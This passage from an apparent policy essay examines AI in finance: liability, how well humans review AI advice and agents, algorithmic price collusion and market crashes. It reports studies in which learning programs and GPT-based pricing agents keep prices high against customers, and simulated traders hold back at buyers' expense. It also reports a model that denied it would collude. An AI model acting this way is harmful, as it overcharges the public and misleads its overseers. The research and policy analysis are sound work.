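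A computer could apply this formula every month without anyone approving the result. On Kydland and Prescott's reasoning, this full automation might be better than leaving the choice to a committee, but a law requiring human discretion over every interest rate decision would forbid it. People would still have to supply the formula's inputs, since nobody observes the output gap directly. If statisticians first estimate a gap of zero and later revise it to −2%, the 7% rate should have been 6%. Taylor didn't want central banks to follow the formula mechanically, and noted that the Federal Reserve had departed from it after the stock market crash of 1987.

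The argument doesn't extend to self-optimising systems. Taylor's rule helps because it is fixed and public, and because people chose it. Workers can agree wages in January knowing how the bank will respond to inflation in June. A system that rewrites its own rule can't give them that assurance, and it might fall into the trap. Suppose it replays last year with different inflation rates, as the hypothetical treasury agent replays the day's payments with different buffers. The replay holds last year's wages fixed, so three extra points of inflation improve the score from 0 to −4.5, and the system changes its rule. A system that looked further ahead might learn to protect its reputation, but so might a human committee. Kydland and Prescott's result therefore supports automating a rule that people have fixed and counts against letting software choose a new one.

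### Where liability fails

Critics reply that liability works badly when losses spread through the financial system, when nobody can establish the cause, or when the decision-maker is the state.

Firms that cause systemic losses don't pay for all of them. Suppose the agent that might misdirect £6 million would also cause £60 million of losses at firms further along the chain, which have no claim against the bank. A control that costs £1 million a year and halves the 10% chance of failure would prevent expected losses of £3.3 million a year, but the bank won't buy it because it would save the bank only £300,000. A large enough loss could also bankrupt the bank, and then the victims would not get paid even if they won in court.

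Harm can occur without anyone doing wrong. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that AI agents watching for risk on their owners' behalf could start a bank run, FedScoop reports. Each agent would move its owner's savings to a safer bank, exactly as instructed, and a sound bank might fail by the evening. This has not happened, but if it did, the failed bank would have no one to sue. GFMA accepts that similar AI systems might fail together or herd into the same trades, and that dependence on a few AI suppliers is a systemic risk that individual firms can't manage. Broughel, too, would allow regulation where current law is inadequate and markets fail substantially.

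This objection is strong against relying on liability but weaker against technology neutrality. Capital and liquidity requirements apply before anyone suffers a loss, and they don't depend on whether people or software run the bank. Britain's system for large payments has long expected banks to send set shares of the day's payments by set times. A rule like that would limit how long the treasury agent could delay payments to other banks, without any test of its autonomy. The weakness of such rules is that regulators choose the numbers from experience. A bank with enough cash for a run by worried people might not have enough for a run by software, which is one reason to share Breeden's doubt that neutral rules will remain sufficient.

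Opaque causes are a problem mainly where a victim has to prove fault. If the treasury agent held back a family's house payment, the family would need to know which version of the rule was running that day and why it had changed. Even the bank may not know why an agent built on a supplier's language model behaved as it did. GFMA says most such models come from a few companies that don't give banks access to their training data or testing methods, and it wants suppliers to share responsibility. That request fits poorly with its view that existing arrangements are enough.

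Lawmakers could make the bank strictly liable, so that the family would still have to show that they lost the house because of the late payment, but not that anyone had been careless. The EU's new product liability law makes producers of defective software strictly liable, however autonomous the software is. But it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, and most harm from economic decisions is purely financial. Small losses need a different remedy, because few customers will sue over a £3 overcharge. A regulator that can fine the firm for all the overcharges together would help, and its powers could also apply regardless of autonomy.

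The objection is strongest when the state uses the software. No one can win damages from a central bank for causing a recession with its interest rate, and American law generally protects the federal government from claims over policy judgements. When a public body does pay compensation, the money comes from taxpayers, so the officials who chose the software lose nothing directly. They largely lack the incentive that might lead a bank to buy a £200,000 control.

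Public law has remedies that don't depend on whether a system is autonomous. Courts can overturn an unlawful decision, and a legislature can require every benefits office to give reasons that a claimant can check and challenge. Under that rule, an office whose software rewrote its formula overnight would have to explain the new formula or stop using it.

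## Whether human review restrains the system

The office could also have an official approve each decision before it takes effect. A bar on autonomous decisions assumes that this approval matters, because a person's decision is supposed to differ in substance from the software's. Supporters of limits also rely on reviewers, but mainly for the largest or riskiest actions. Opponents of special rules doubt that requiring a signature adds much. Most tests of how well people review a computer's advice have had discouraging results.

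### Two kinds of mistake

Reviewers who accept wrong advice show automation bias. A loan officer might refuse a bakery a loan because its score is low, although the accounts on her desk show a healthy business. She might also miss a forged bank statement because the software raised no alert. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting sound advice, such as when an officer turns away a good borrower whom the software correctly approved.

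The same officer can accept wrong scores and overrule correct ones, and reducing one mistake may make the other more common. If the bank warns her that the score is unreliable, she may catch more of its errors but also overrule it more often when it is right.

### What oversight policies assume

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies require.

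His examples from criminal justice include both kinds of mistake. London police officers who checked a facial recognition system's matches judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so their discretion added bias.

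In the studies Green cites, automation bias persisted after training, and even after explicit instructions to check the machine. Explaining the machine's recommendations sometimes made people trust wrong ones more. However, one evaluation found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, so human review does sometimes work as intended. Most of this research predates the language models that now draft credit assessments.

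### Experiments in lending and hiring

The best evidence on lending comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources. The lending half of the experiment worked as follows:

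1. Volunteers received a loan of 100 units of play money, worth about €4.30, which an investment then tripled. They could return as much or as little as they liked to the lender.
2. The researchers trained software to predict which volunteers would return the most.
3. Each banker saw 12 pairs of these borrowers and chose one from each pair. The banker's pay was whatever one of the chosen borrowers had returned.

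Some bankers decided without AI. Others got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The human resources staff had a similar task, choosing between job applicants.

Participants followed a generic, discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

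Yet the participants didn't follow either AI closely. When the software graded a candidate two points higher, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and her colleagues therefore conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The software's small influence on each decision was still enough to reverse the direction of discrimination across the whole group.

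EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion well. It is weaker evidence of how often a loan officer would spot a plain error, because participants saw only six facts about each borrower. The software was also a conventional prediction model, not a language model.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied hiring with simulated AI advice, some of which reproduced racial biases they had measured in language models. They had 528 people in the United States screen résumés. In each of the 1,526 rounds analysed, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two were white, two were equally well-qualified candidates from another racial group, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable.

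Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices closely matched its bias, with no statistically significant difference. When it recommended only one group for a well-paid job, they favoured that group about 90% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

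The four main candidates were equally good, so following the advice was not a mistake in any single round. Each participant also saw only one round with the most extreme bias, and nobody could have recognised discrimination from that round alone. An employer would have to compare hundreds of decisions to find it. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short of addressing the problem.

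### An experiment with benefits caseworkers

A test with right and wrong answers gives a clearer measure of review. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions each about food stamps, an American benefit that helps poor households buy food. The caseworkers help people apply and are employed by charities. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

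A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without a chatbot and got 49% of the questions right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance so that their accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% across caseworkers. On average, the suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy by 21 percentage points.

The researchers also looked separately at 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion:

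| Difficulty | Right answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered correctly on their own. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the 30% figure is rough, but the pattern is the same at every level of difficulty.

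Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time got only 76% of their answers right, so the chatbot alone would have done better on these questions. Caseworkers couldn't tell how accurate their chatbot was, either. The correlation between perceived and true accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Results in a real office could be better or worse than in the study. The researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools, which a caseworker would normally have. They also chose difficult questions, and only about half resembled the participants' daily work. But multiple-choice questions are easier for a chatbot. The real chatbot that inspired the study scored 85% on them but 76% on a sample in which it had to write its own answers. Its use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot, according to Digital Government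 Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, so an office can't assume that staff will keep consulting a tool that helps them.

### How people supervise agents at work

Experiments last an hour or less, while a treasurer might supervise an agent for years. The largest body of evidence on longer use comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn this off.

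People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to watching for trouble.

That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users catch. In 32% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. When people review actions one by one, they approve 93% of them, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop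 illusion*. That could be because the users are careless or because the agent is good.

When agents built by Anthropic's customers worked on the simplest tasks, a person was involved in 87% of their actions, compared with only 67% on highly complex tasks. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical.

These figures are weak evidence about finance. Nearly half of the customers' agent activity was software engineering, and finance made up a few percent at most. Programmers can test code before releasing it, but a treasurer can't test whether a £20 million payment will reach the right bank without sending it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in finance may take significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades agents ordered were real or simulated. Only 0.8% of the customers' agent actions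 appeared irreversible, but the share would probably be much higher for an agent that makes payments.

The measurements are also weaker because Anthropic had its own model classify the customers' data. In checks, the model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower. Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from the absence of such a requirement, though the experiments on reviewers independently support its claim that approval would not necessarily improve safety.

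### How many errors remain

Suppose software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors corrects 6 and leaves 14. If she also overturns 2% of the 980 correct decisions, she creates about 20 new errors. The bank ends up with about 34 wrong decisions instead of the 20 it would have had without review.

In general, if the software makes *W* errors in *N* decisions, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions, the number of errors left is:

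*E* = *W*(1 − *c*) + (*N* − *W*)*f*

| Errors before review | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| 20 | 6 | 20 | 34 |
| 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |

The reviewer in the last row is no better than the one above her, but she helps because the software makes more errors for her to find and fewer correct decisions for her to overturn. If it made only 20 errors, she would help only if she overturned fewer than about 0.6% of its correct decisions.

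The rates in this example are invented, and real ones can be worse. On the 35 questions in the caseworker experiment, people answered correctly less than a fifth of the time when shown a wrong suggestion, and still got more than a quarter wrong when shown a correct one. A loan officer with a full file should do better than the people in the experiment.

Counting errors also treats them as equally serious. In the second row, review is still worthwhile if each error it catches would have done more than about 3.3 times as much harm as each error it introduces. Payments could easily meet that condition, because a payment held by mistake may arrive a day late, while the money from a bad payment that goes through may be lost. The case for review is weaker in a benefits office if wrongly stopping a family's money does about as much harm as paying the wrong person.

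### What makes review work better

Time is the most obvious condition. Participants in the hiring experiment had less than a minute for each résumé, and the caseworkers typically spent 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds without one. Neither experiment varied the time available, so they don't show how much a longer review would help. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip checks when other tasks demand their attention. A loan officer may therefore rely more on the score on a busy day.

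More time doesn't help a reviewer much if they have nothing to check against. The caseworkers saw a description of the client, a question and a suggestion, but no policy manual. Gosciak and her colleagues propose that chatbots quote the relevant rule word for word, so that a motivated caseworker can verify the answer. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County probably knew things about a family that weren't in the algorithm's data, which may explain why they caught so many errors. California also requires managers to check some dismissals against other evidence.

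How often a system makes errors also affects how people review it. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers were more likely to agree with the chatbot the more often they had already agreed with it. The effect was small over 45 questions, but none of these experiments tested errors as rare as one payment in 10,000.

Reviewers also need authority to refuse a recommendation, but formal authority is not enough. American judges have ample authority and have often used it badly. Bankers and human resources staff may have authority they are reluctant to use. After their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A loan officer who saw her role this way would probably approve a recommendation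 she thought unfair if it suited the bank.

Accountability can push reviewers in either direction. If a manager asks an officer to justify every override of the software but never a decision to follow it, following it is safer for her career. Green also warns that oversight policies shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the front-line staff who operate it. A financial stake in the result isn't sufficient either, since the bankers in the Commission's experiment lost money by ignoring good advice. They had no feedback on how their choices had turned out, and several of those interviewed said they lacked it at work too. A bank can provide this feedback by telling officers which of the loans they approved against the software's advice went unpaid.

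### What the evidence means for each position

If an official's signature is enough to comply with a bar on autonomous AI, the software's errors and biases could pass into the official's decisions largely unchanged. Supporters of a bar can argue that this is a reason to exclude the software altogether. Green partly agrees. He argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that it doesn't trust without frequent overrides, but he rejects a general prohibition. He would require agencies to justify each system in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it. This would in effect bar any system that hasn't met these conditions, whether or not it acts alone.

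The legitimacy argument for a bar is that an official must be able to give reasons for a decision, however low the system's error rate. A caseworker who can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one would struggle to explain why she accepted it. To give reasons, she would have to understand the case well enough to decide it without the software, which would take up much of the time that automation was meant to save.

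The evidence changes how much supporters of limits should expect from a reviewer. The earlier estimate that a bank should review payments above £125,000 assumed that reviewers notice 80% of errors. If they notice 30%, the figure rises to about £333,000, because each review prevents less harm. A bank with poor reviewers therefore has reason to review fewer payments and rely more on controls that don't depend on anyone's attention, such as daily caps and lists of approved payees. To know whether review makes its payments safer, the bank also needs to measure both how many errors its reviewers catch and how many good payments they hold up.

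Opponents of special rules can claim support for GFMA's view that a manual review may add nothing in low-risk uses. The evidence gives less support to the idea that firms can judge for themselves which controls work. The caseworkers' opinions of their chatbot were almost unrelated to its accuracy, so a bank that only asks its staff whether the software is reliable will learn little. Rules on outcomes also need someone to check a lender's overall results, because neither a woman refused a loan nor the officer who signed her letter can see whether the bank refuses women more often than similar men. A supervisor could require every lender to publish or report that comparison, whether software, staff or both made the decisions.

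## Whether learning systems raise prices against the public interest

Some harm doesn't show up even in one firm's overall results, because it depends on how several firms behave together. Suppose two petrol stations are across the road from each other. If their owners agree to charge €1.90 a litre, they break competition law. If each owner only watches the other's sign and decides that a price cut would start a price war, drivers may pay the same €1.90, but the law generally allows it because the owners made no agreement. Economists call this second case tacit collusion.

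The law tolerates tacit collusion partly because people find it very hard to sustain without talking to one another. Software might sustain it more easily. If two competing firms each install a self-optimising system whose only objective is profit, the systems could learn to charge what a cartel would charge without either firm breaking the law.

### Two pricing programs in a simulated market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the standard experiment on whether learning systems raise prices. Two pricing programs in a simulated market each sold a similar product that cost 1 to make, and chose one of 15 prices every period. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, could not communicate,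 and were not told to cooperate.

Both programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table with a row for every situation (the two prices charged in the last period, which makes 225 combinations) and a column for each of the 15 prices. The number in a cell, *Q*, estimates how much profit the firm will make, now and later, if it charges that price in that situation. At first a program picks prices at random. Over time, it increasingly picks the price with the highest value in its table. After each period it updates the cell it has just used:

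new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

- *s* is the situation and *a* is the price the program charged in it.
- *π* is the profit it made that period.
- *s′* is the new situation, and max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest value in the table for it.
- *δ* is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit next period. It was 0.95 in the main experiment.
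- *α* is the learning rate, the weight on new information. It was 0.15.

Suppose a cell has a value of 100, the firm makes a profit of 7, and the best value in the next situation is also 100. The new value is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (7 + 95) = 100.3, so the program becomes slightly more likely to charge that price again. Because the formula counts later profits, a program can learn that a price cut raises profit now but loses more later, even though the formula has no term for cartels and includes the rival only as part of the situation.

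Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit-gain index:

*Δ* = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the firms earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. Suppose each firm would make a profit of £100,000 a month under competition and £150,000 if a single owner set both prices. If each actually makes £140,000, the index is 40,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.8. Customers lose more than the firms gain, because some customers stop buying at the higher prices.

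The index was between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of settings, and 0.85 in the main experiment. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, still well above the competitive level. Most of the gain disappeared when the programs had no memory of past prices or gave very little weight to future profits.

### What happens after a price cut

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, for example from a shared price of 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then returned to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the total profit of the program that made it. The researchers interpreted the price war as a punishment like those cartels use to deter cheating,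 and concluded that the programs had learned genuine tacit collusion.

Newer work has weakened this interpretation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same high prices and the same price war after a forced price cut. They then forced one program to *raise* its price, which human cartels are not known to punish, and the rival still cut its price in 960 of the pairs. They also calculated the best strategy against each rival and found that a program could have earned 17.5% more on average by undercutting more cleverly than it did in the forced cut. On this evidence, prices stay high because neither program tries the profitable deviations, and no effective threat is needed.

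The gain from undercutting was smaller, at 10.4%, when the programs were trained until their behaviour stabilised, as in Calvano and colleagues' study, but only five pairs were tested this way. Theory also suggests that high prices do not require punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) sets out conditions under which Q-learning programs settle on high prices with punishment and others under which they do so without it.

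Customers pay the same high price whether or not punishment sustains it, but the explanation matters for choosing a remedy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze their trained programs and paired each with one from another run. A price index on the same scale, from 0 to 1, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. A frozen program that learned its prices against one rival may therefore price almost competitively against another. Programs that keep learning are more worrying. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different runs and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took.

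### Slow learning and artificial markets

Q-learning is slow. At one typical setting, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise well before then, and that firms can train programs in a simulator before using them. The second reply is only partly convincing, because much of what a program learns is useless against an unfamiliar rival.

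The simulated market was also much simpler than a real one. When the researchers made demand vary randomly, the profit gain was still 70% to 80%, but it fell below 60% when a competitor kept entering and leaving the market. The researchers did not test several such complications together.

A more damaging criticism is that the result depends on how engineers design the programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most of this research uses Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms use it widely. It also cites work in which programs that experiment enough do not collude. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that increasing the number of possible prices from 15 to 200, with the same amount of training, reduced their price index from 0.64 to 0.23. They also describe an experiment by John Asker and colleagues in which short-sighted programs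 priced competitively if they estimated what the prices they had not charged would have earned.

A regulator could use these findings to require safer designs. But firms currently choose the design, and a firm that tries several programs and keeps the most profitable may end up with one that holds prices high, even if nobody there intended it.

### Prices at German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how it affected margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays. Their 2020 working paper, listed under Assad's name at Queen's University in Canada, gives these results:

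| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station (monopoly) | No increase |
| All markets with more than one station | Up 9% where a station adopted the software |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 28% |

Margins rose only where stations competed, and in markets with two stations only where both used the software. This fits tacit collusion much better than improved demand forecasting or cost control, which should also have helped stations with no competitor. On a hypothetical margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about 2.2 cents, or €1.12 for a 50-litre tank. A driver would hardly notice, but the total across a country would be a great deal of money.

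The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software or when, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set prices, such as how often it changed them. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available, which makes other causes less likely, such as a new manager who also raised margins. Stations may also have adopted the software because their margins were already changing, so the researchers also used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station. Random mistakes about who had adopted would usually make the measured effect too small.

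The study is good evidence that pricing software can raise prices, but weaker evidence that the software learns to do so. The researchers could see the stations' prices but not the code. The software might have followed a simple rule, such as matching any price cut within minutes, which would also discourage rivals from cutting prices. The researchers said they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software company.

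### Language models that set prices

Language models largely avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained when deployed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two agents built on GPT-4 into a market like Calvano's for 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. Its main instruction was to maximise the firm's long-run profit. It was not told to cooperate or avoid price wars, or that its competitor was a computer.

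The agents charged more than the competitive price, and how much more depended on a few words in their instructions. One version included a reminder not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and the other a note that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both sound harmless, but agents given the first version charged substantially more and earned profits close to a monopolist's. The agents didn't need the note about sales, because they could already state, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

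Fish and colleagues looked for the reason in the agents' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those expressed a wish to avoid one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, and let it set its price again. The warning raised prices modestly, by about 5% of a monopolist's markup over cost, and notes about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about as much.

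The main experiment used a model from 2023, but Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with the much newer GPT-5.2, with random noise in the market, and when the two firms use different kinds of pricing software. They acknowledge that their market is simple and that they studied only one length of time. It is also uncertain how long such prices would last if a human competitor deliberately tried to exploit the agents. But if prices are set daily, 300 periods is less than a year, which is short enough to matter in practice. Fish and colleagues also report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools.

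The agents changed only their notes, not the underlying model, so a law requiring firms to lock their models might not affect the prices. A firm would also learn little by asking its agent whether it would collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT this in 2024, it said it would not.

Learning systems can also produce results other than high prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments in which firms run by language models divided markets by specialising in different products, without communicating directly. It also cites research this year in which an online platform and its sellers separately learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of customers' shopping agents. Competition authorities usually look for collusion between rivals, so they could easily miss an arrangement between a platform and its sellers.

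### Traders that hold back

Learning systems may also distort prices in financial markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates traders that have private information and use reinforcement learning. Suppose several traders know that a company's profits will disappoint. Each wants to sell before the others, so heavy selling soon brings the share price down to what the shares are worth. If they all sell slowly, the price stays too high for longer and each makes more money, partly at the expense of buyers in the meantime, such as a pension fund.

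The simulated traders learned to hold back in this way without any agreement, communication or intent. In some conditions they were held back by a threat, since they all began trading aggressively if the price moved too far. The other mechanism, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji call "biased learning" in a 2023 version, involves no threat. A trader tries a large sale, loses money through bad luck, gives large sales a low value and stops trying them. The lender whose model stopped lending to florists after three unlucky defaults made the same mistake. It cost the lender money, whereas the traders all earn more if they all make it.

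Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, so it can't occur without agreement or intent. He is right about the everyday meaning of the word, and probably about the law, but the pension fund overpays either way. A better reason for caution is that the Wharton study is a simulation, and there is no field evidence on learning traders comparable to the petrol study.

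### How the law has responded

The main US law on cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires an agreement, so enforcement has concentrated on competitors that share a pricing system. The best-known case is against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords using confidential data from other landlords. In November 2025 the company settled with the US Department of Justice. Daniel Glad, the department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, explained in his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code* that RealPage may now use only rental data at least 12 months old and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor checks its compliance. The settlement allows algorithmic pricing in general and does not require a person to approve each rent.

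Competitors' use of the same software is not enough to prove an agreement. Glad contrasted a case against Yardi, another supplier of rental software, with two cases about hotel software. A court in Seattle allowed the Yardi case to continue, but judges dismissed the hotel cases, mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves.

Glad also explained how competitors could influence each other's prices through a language model. Many AI providers train their models on what users type in, so two firms could do this if they knowingly gave the same model their confidential prices and followed its recommendations. He warned that "the model did it" would not count as compliance. Courts have never tested the criminal law on pricing algorithms, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*, so it is unclear how far a criminal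 case could go. A 2015 prosecution ended in a plea deal.

California is one of two states that have gone further. Its Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms", which two or more people use and which rely on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using one in a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

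New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rented homes. It applies to software that collects data such as rents from two or more landlords, analyses the data and recommends rents or lease terms. The law treats knowingly or recklessly following those recommendations as an unlawful agreement, so nobody has to prove that the landlords discussed anything.

| Rule | Autonomy | Learning | Shared data | Agreement |
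|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | May help to prove an agreement | Required |
| RealPage settlement | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main target | Not needed for a breach |
| California's AB 325 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Required | Required, unless there is coercion |
| New York's rent law | Irrelevant | Irrelevant by itself | Main target | Assumed from use of the software |

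### Programs that share nothing

None of these rules clearly covers two firms with separate programs that learn to keep prices high. Calvano's programs had no common supplier, shared no confidential data and made no agreement. The wording of New York's law isn't limited to confidential data, so it might cover a landlord's own program if it collected rivals' advertised rents, but the law would not apply to a petrol station.

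Requiring human approval of every price would probably not help. A station manager who sees a recommended price of €1.90, with a note that a cut might start a price war, has no reason to reject it, because the advice is sensible and she could lawfully have reached the same conclusion herself. A bar on self-optimisation would stop a Q-learning program from adapting to its rival, but it would affect agents like those of Fish and colleagues only if it also covered stored notes.

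Regulating outcomes is difficult too, because nobody can observe what the competitive price would have been. A station's margins may rise because a rival has closed for repairs, so a regulator that punished every increase would punish many innocent firms.

Testing the programs themselves is more promising. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities and courts demand firms' pricing software and run it in a simulation of their market, which they could not do with human managers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recommend switching off a program's learning, testing it against unfamiliar rivals as well as its usual one, and forcing prices both up and down. If the program is a language model, testers could also vary its instructions. The tests would be only as good as the simulated market. An authority would also need the power to act on the results without proving an agreement between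 firms. But if a station's program charged €1.90 against the program across the road and €1.75 against an unfamiliar one in the same conditions, the authority would have good reason to make the station change its program.

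## Whether many autonomous systems destabilise markets

An authority can test a petrol station's pricing program against the one used by its rival across the road. In a stock market, thousands of programs trade the same shares, and each might pass its own tests while together they push a price far from what the shares are worth. Programs that learn to collude may keep a price wrong for months, but if they all sell at once, the price can collapse in minutes, and a fund that has to sell then may not survive.

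### How a small fall grows

Suppose 40 funds own shares in the same bank, and each lets an AI agent trade them.

1. A news site wrongly reports that the bank has missed a debt payment.
2. The agents run on similar models and read the same report, so most of them sell.
3. The share price falls.
4. Each agent takes the fall as further evidence of trouble and sells more.

The size of the crash depends on how strongly traders react to the fall itself. If the first wave of selling lowers the price by *d* percent, and every fall of 1% leads to sales that lower it by another *k* percent, the total fall is:

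*d* + *dk* + *dk*² + … = *d* ÷ (1 − *k*)

If the price first falls by 2%, the total fall is 2.5% when *k* is 0.2 and 10% when *k* is 0.8. If *k* is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until buyers who ignore the trend arrive or someone halts trading. *k* is small when some traders doubt the report and buy, and large when everyone's agent reasons the same way.

None of these agents has malfunctioned. If each sells €20 million of shares, every fund is within its €25 million limit, but together the 40 agents have sold €800 million. A single faulty program is a different problem, because other traders can profit by taking the opposite side of its trades, and its owner can switch it off.

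People can cause the same spiral without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 describes hedge funds that use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market contacts told the Bank that sales by such funds had contributed to this year's fall in French bond prices and the corresponding rise in yields.

### The flash crash of May 2010

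Simple automation has already produced a crash of this kind. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in a joint report in September 2010.

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

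High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised trading volume, and the fund manager's program responded to higher volume by selling faster. The price fell 3% in four minutes and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

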